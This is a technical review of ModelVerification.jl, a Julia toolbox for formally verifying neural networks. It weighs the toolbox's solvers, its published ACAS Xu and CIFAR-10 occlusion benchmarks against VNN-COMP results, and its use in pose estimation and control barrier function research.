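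For example, take dx/dt = −x with a starting value x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. At time 0.5, the second-degree polynomial is x₀(1 − 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.625x₀, and the error is between −0.023 and 0, so x is between 0.539 and 0.688. Adding the third-degree term narrows the range to 0.543 to 0.668, close to the true range of 0.546 to 0.667. This works because the polynomial keeps x₀ as a variable. A method that stored only ranges would combine the largest x with the smallest rate of decay, so its range would widen while the true range shrinks.

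The result is sound but incomplete, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. A full fourth-degree polynomial in 10 variables has 1,001 coefficients, while one in the 3,072 values of a small colour image has nearly 4 trillion. The standard construction also needs a smooth function, so it suits tanh or sigmoid activations better than ReLUs, which have a corner at zero.

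The paper calls the solver `ODETaylor`, while the propagation documentation calls it `ODEProp`. Intelligent Control Lab may have built it on an existing Julia library, ReachabilityAnalysis.jl. The paper's example uses the same input box as the example in that library's introduction (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software), though this is weak evidence. The library is a reasonable alternative if the toolbox's own solver fails.

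Verifying a network that controls a physical system is a different problem, because the analysis has to alternate between the network and the system's equations. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) presents a method that uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system, with sound conversions between them. A tool of this kind, such as JuliaReach, is a better choice for checking a whole control loop.

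### Solvers missing from the documentation

The paper lists alpha-beta-CROWN, interval bound propagation (IBP), CROWN, zonotope, star, MN-BaB and NeuralODE methods. Most of these have a counterpart in the documentation. IBP is essentially Ai2 with boxes. The documentation lists Alpha-CROWN as a supported solver but has no separate entry for it. The NeuralODE method has at least a propagation function.

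The toolbox lacks MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound method that Claudio Ferrari and colleagues introduced in 2022. MN-BaB places joint constraints on groups of ReLUs. In the example, such a constraint could directly limit ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to at most 1, a limit that boxes don't capture. The toolbox's solver reference, overview and table of input sets all omit the method, so anyone who needs it will probably have to use the original MN-BaB code.

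### Matching a solver to the problem

It usually makes sense to start with a solver that needs little compute and switch to a tighter one only if the result is "unknown". For residual networks, ImageStar and ImageZono are the safest solvers to start with, because they are the only ones for which the documentation gives explicit rules for rejoining branches. For ordinary networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, CROWN is the best candidate in principle, but the documentation describes only its ReLU rule, so it should be tested on a small network first.

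| Network | Goal | Try first | If that is inconclusive or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, at most 29 ReLUs per layer | A definite answer | ExactReach | Ai2 with zonotopes |
| Fully connected ReLU, few inputs | A proof or a concrete failure | Ai2 with zonotopes, bisecting the input | Ai2 with stars, plus an attack |
| Fully connected or convolutional ReLU, many inputs | Robustness when every input varies separately | CROWN with a box | Beta-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs |
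| Convolutional ReLU | Robustness along a line between two images | ImageZono | ImageStar |
| Convolutional ReLU | Robustness for blends of three or more images | ImageStar | Separate runs with fewer images |
| Residual ReLU | Robustness along a line between two images | ImageZono | ImageStar, then alpha-beta-CROWN |
| NeuralODE with smooth activations | Limits on the output at a given time | `ODETaylor` | Smaller input boxes, or ReachabilityAnalysis.jl |
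| Controller acting on a physical system | Safety of the whole loop | JuliaReach | Shorter time spans or smaller starting sets |

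## Judging the published tests and applications

The June 2024 paper on ModelVerification.jl contains two experiments. One compares the toolbox's speed with that of three leading verifiers on ACAS Xu, and the other checks how a black block over part of a photograph affects two residual networks. The lab later revised the paper, so the results below describe the toolbox as it was in 2024.

### Speed on ACAS Xu

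Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters, five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The Intelligent Control Lab tested property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

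The toolbox took 3.34 seconds per network on average. The paper gives averages of 8.37 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN, 13.60 for Marabou and 9.12 for PyRAT, which came first, second and third in VNN-COMP 2023. ModelVerification.jl was also the fastest tool on most networks.

The lab timed only its own toolbox and copied the other times from the competition. The organizers' report, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), lists a time for every tool on every network, so readers can check the copied times. The first 45 ACAS Xu entries appear to be for property 1. The organizers also measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and seem to have subtracted it from the listed times.

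| Tool | Machine | Start-up (s) | Average in the toolbox's paper (s) | Average without start-up (s) | ACAS Xu cases solved, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelVerification.jl | CPU | not stated | 3.34 | not stated | not reported |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | CPU and GPU | 5.7 | 8.37 | about 2.7 | 185 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 3.4 | 9.12 | 3.5 | 182 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1.1 | 13.60 | 12.5 | 181 |
| nnenum | CPU | 0.9 | not included | 2.2 | 186 |

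For Marabou, 12.5 plus 1.1 gives the 13.60 seconds in the toolbox's paper. Alpha-beta-CROWN's figures also add up to the paper's time, within rounding, so the paper's times for these two tools almost certainly include start-up. PyRAT's figures, 3.5 and 3.4, add up to only 6.9, and it is unclear where the paper's 9.12 seconds comes from.

The paper does not state whether the toolbox's own 3.34 seconds include start-up, which could reverse the ranking. Julia compiles functions when a program first calls them, so a fresh session can spend several seconds before it solves anything. If the lab left that time out, the fair comparison is with the column without start-up, where alpha-beta-CROWN is faster than ModelVerification.jl, PyRAT is about level with it, and only Marabou is clearly slower.

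The choice of tools for comparison matters too. The lab picked the top three overall, which excluded nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that came fifth. But nnenum came first on ACAS Xu and solved every case. On property 1, it averaged 2.2 seconds without start-up and 3.1 with it, even though one network took 61.4 seconds, and its median was 0.8 seconds. By either average, nnenum was slightly faster than ModelVerification.jl, and it ran on the same family of machine.

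The hardware looks reasonably fair. Teams chose from a few Amazon cloud machines of similar cost. Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum used an "m5" machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The lab also used an m5 but doesn't give its size. Alpha-beta-CROWN had 32 virtual processors and a GPU, though the GPU probably helps little on networks this small.

The competition's scoring is a bigger problem for anyone comparing speeds. In 2023, Brix and colleagues gave no bonus for fast answers. A proof that took 100 seconds, within the limit of 116, earned as much as one that took one second, so the teams had little reason to save a few seconds. Marabou's time is exactly 7.02 seconds on 20 of the 45 networks, which suggests that some fixed stage took up most of that time.

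Property 1 also covers only about a quarter of the benchmark. The full set has 186 cases, made up of four properties tested on all 45 networks and six more tested on one network each. Property 1 is true for every network, so the test never required the toolbox to find a violation, although 47 of the 186 cases contain one. Some of the other cases are much harder. On one, alpha-beta-CROWN took 59 seconds and nnenum took 4.4, while the other four entrants gave no answer.

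The result still suggests that ModelVerification.jl can prove properties of small networks with few inputs in a few seconds, which is enough for many control problems. It does not show that the toolbox is faster than the best alternatives. The paper also doesn't say which of the toolbox's solvers took 3.34 seconds.

Anyone who reruns the test from the 139 MB archive that Intelligent Control Lab prepared for the CAV reviewers can measure how much of the total time is loading and compilation. They can time the whole command in a fresh Julia session, time a second call to `verify` in the same session, and subtract the second time from the first.

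### The occlusion test

For the second experiment, the lab took 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and placed a 6 × 6 black block at random on each. It used the ImageZono solver to check two residual networks:

| Network | Parameters | Holds | Violated | Unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet2b | 112,000 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 93.51 |
| ResNet4b | 123,000 | 72 | 28 | 0 | 1,086.40 |

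The times are probably totals for all 100 images, which would mean about 0.9 seconds per image for the smaller network and 10.9 for the larger one.

The absence of unknown results depends heavily on the input set, which the paper never defines. Each set is probably a line between an image and its occluded copy, which would give it only one degree of freedom. A set that let every colour value inside the block vary separately would have 108, and the usual robustness test, which lets every value in the image vary slightly, has 3,072. Along a line, a ReLU network's output is made up of straight segments, so a program can often trace it exactly from one end to the other. Even checking a thousand points on the line would find most violations, though it wouldn't prove that there are none.

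An earlier competition shows how much harder the usual test is. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) used CIFAR-10 networks with the same names and numbers of layers. When every pixel could vary slightly, plain CROWN proved robustness for 26.88% of images on ResNet-2B and only 0.24% on ResNet-4B, at what appears to be the larger of two disturbance sizes. An attack failed to fool the networks on 54.82% and 61.41% of images respectively, so about 61% of images on ResNet-4B were neither proved robust nor shown to be vulnerable. CROWN is a different method from ImageZono, but the gap between their results is so wide that the choice of input set probably explains most of it.

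The same source also gives reason to doubt that the block caused all of the 46 and 28 violations. It lists the networks' accuracy on undisturbed images as 69.25% for ResNet-2B and 77.20% for ResNet-4B. The toolbox's paper doesn't mention removing images that the networks already misclassified. If the lab used the same trained networks and kept those images, about 31 of ResNet2b's 46 violations and 23 of ResNet4b's 28 would have nothing to do with the block, leaving roughly 15 and 5 that it caused. This seems more plausible than the literal reading, in which covering 3.5% of the picture makes a network misclassify it almost half the time.

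The lab attributes ResNet4b's longer time to its larger number of "holds" results. That can be only part of the reason, because ResNet4b took almost twelve times as long as ResNet2b with only a third more proofs. The 2021 report lists 6,244 neurons for ResNet-2B and 14,436 for ResNet-4B. Undecided ReLUs add generators to a zonotope, and every later layer has to process them, so 2.3 times as many neurons can mean more than 5 times as much work. ResNet4b also has nine convolutional layers to ResNet2b's five. If network size is the main cause, much larger networks will quickly become impractical with ImageZono, whatever share of the properties holds.

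The experiment provides evidence that the toolbox can process residual networks from start to finish and reach a definite answer on simple image sets. But the lab ran no other tool on the same images, so readers can't tell whether 93.51 seconds is fast. Each proof also covers only one of the block's 729 possible positions. ResNet4b is small compared with an image classifier in the VNN-COMP 2023 benchmarks, which had 138 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 properties of that classifier, though the benchmark's properties start with changes to a single pixel.

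### Competition results and current alternatives

ModelVerification.jl was not one of the seven entrants in VNN-COMP 2023, and it does not appear to have entered since. Eight teams took part in 2025. The lab knows the competition well, since Liu is one of the 2023 report's four authors.

Because the toolbox has not entered the competition, it has missed a demanding check of its correctness. In 2023, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When two tools gave conflicting results, the organizers required a counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and ran it through the network. Brix and colleagues recorded 35 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 35 for NNV and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. All of NeuralSAT's came from misreading the constraints in the specification files, which is unrelated to the solver's mathematics.

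Marabou had a more worrying failure on a benchmark of vision transformers. It reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the alpha-beta-CROWN team then helped uncover a soundness problem. Gurobi, the commercial optimizer Marabou relied on, could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Marabou is mature and widely used. The mistake came to light because a rival team had worked on the same problems, and bugs in ModelVerification.jl have had fewer chances to surface.

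Users can make up for some of this themselves, because the competition's networks, specifications and results are public. The 186 ACAS Xu cases are a good place to start, since they include both true and false properties and several tools have solved nearly all of them. ModelVerification.jl has a serious bug if it returns "holds" for any case where another tool has a valid counterexample.

For ordinary feedforward, convolutional and residual networks, alpha-beta-CROWN is the leading tool. It scored 930.9 out of 1,000 in the 2023 competition, while second-place Marabou scored 594.1. The organizers noted that the best tools were converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound. ModelVerification.jl's CROWN solvers follow the same general approach, so alpha-beta-CROWN's advantage probably comes more from years of optimization than from its basic method.

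The lab's argument that users would otherwise need both Python and MATLAB has also weakened since 2024. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates a MATLAB interface to alpha-beta-CROWN, available since R2026a. The example covers only ACAS Xu, so users would have to check whether the interface accepts a given residual network. If it does, MATLAB users may be able to handle residual networks and NeuralODEs without learning another language.

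VeriVITAL's *NNV* has also kept developing. Its documentation describes image sets for three-dimensional volumes and video, and methods for giving probabilistic guarantees and checking fairness. ModelVerification.jl's documentation describes no equivalents. Julia is still an advantage for people who already work in it.

### NeuralODEs

Neither of the 2024 experiments tests the toolbox on NeuralODEs. The paper only shows how to set up a NeuralODE problem, using an example with two inputs, one between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other between −0.1 and 0.1. After one unit of time, one output must lie between 0.2 and 2.8 and the other between 2.2 and 3.2. The paper reports no verdict, running time or computed range for this example.

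TNODEV, the rival tool from Sayed and colleagues, splits the input set automatically, whereas a user of ModelVerification.jl may have to split it by hand. Splitting can help a lot because, for many over-approximations, the excess shrinks roughly with the square of the input set's width. Halving both ranges in the example above would then create four smaller problems, each with about a quarter of the excess.

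That makes TNODEV look like the better first choice for a hard NeuralODE problem, at least on paper. ModelVerification.jl is still worth trying if the input set is small or the user wants to handle NeuralODEs and other networks in one program. The best way to compare them is to run both on the same network, input set and time span, and see which gives the narrower output range. NNV would be a useful third tool to include.

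### Pose estimation

The lab has used the toolbox in at least two research projects. The first, in 2024 with Boeing, dealt with estimating an object's position and orientation (its pose) from a photograph. A neural network finds keypoints on the object, such as corners, and a geometric algorithm then calculates the pose from where they appear in the image.

The property is that the estimated pose stays within a tolerance when the image changes in a specified way. As in the occlusion test, the input set consists of blends of images. The difficulty is on the output side, because the toolbox verifies neural networks and the geometric algorithm isn't one. The researchers therefore worked out how far each keypoint could move before the pose error became too large. In simplified form, if moving keypoint i by one pixel changes the pose by at most sᵢ, and the keypoint may move by dᵢ pixels, it is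 enough that

s₁d₁ + … + sₙdₙ ≤ the allowed pose error.

They chose the limits dᵢ to be as generous as possible. They then treated each pixel as a class, so that an ordinary classification verifier can check "the keypoint stays within this region" as a statement about which class scores highest.

This use of the toolbox is more convincing than the occlusion test because the researchers started with a requirement that an engineer would recognize and derived the network property from it. They reported that the approach worked on realistic image changes and that its main components are sound and complete under certain conditions.

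The researchers had to replace some of the network's operations with ones that are easier to verify, so the proof applies to the modified network, and an operator would need to deploy that version. The guarantee covers only changes around particular photographs, not a new photograph taken from another angle. The simple sum above is reliable only if the sᵢ remain valid over the whole permitted movement, since the effect of moving a keypoint can change as it moves.

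### Control barrier functions

The second project, which members of the lab presented at the robotics conference CoRL in 2024, concerned neural control barrier functions. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state x of a system, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 are meant to be safe. The system can stay among them if, wherever h(x) = 0, the controller has some permitted command u for which

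∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0.

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes and ∇h is the gradient of h. Their product is the rate at which h changes, so the condition means the controller can always stop the system from crossing the boundary.

When h is a neural network, a verifier has to bound the network's gradient as well as its output. For example, suppose the network computes h(x) = 1 − |x|, so the safe states run from −1 to 1, and the system follows dx/dt = −x. At x = 1, the gradient and the rate of change are both −1, so their product is 1 and the system moves back inside. But a verifier that bounds the two factors separately over the interval from −1 to 1 gets a product between −1 and 1, which is inconclusive. On the shorter interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the gradient is always −1 and the product is between 0.9 and 1.1, which proves the condition near x = 1.

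A robot's state may have many dimensions, and covering the boundary with such small pieces soon takes a lot of computation. The lab's method carries linear bounds through both the gradient and the system's equations, which preserves more of the relation between them than plain ranges do. On several robot models, it verified more of the boundary in less time than methods that use plain ranges.

Plain ranges are usually the loosest kind of bound, so beating them is a fairly low bar. The proof also depends on the equations for f, so it may not apply to a real robot with worn joints or an unexpected load. A more immediate limitation for users of the toolbox is that the project's code needs a separate branch of ModelVerification.jl, so they should not expect to verify a control barrier function with the standard version.

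### Use outside the lab

Both projects come from Liu's own group, so they show that the toolbox can support serious research when its developers are available to adapt it. Success by an independent team using only the documentation would be stronger evidence. The credits from Intelligent Control Lab list only people at Carnegie Mellon, although Luca Marzari also had a post at the University of Verona. Boeing's involvement shows industrial interest in the research, but not that the company uses the toolbox in its own engineering. Sayed and colleagues include the toolbox in their survey table, so other specialists know about it. A prospective user will probably find few people outside the lab to ask for help.
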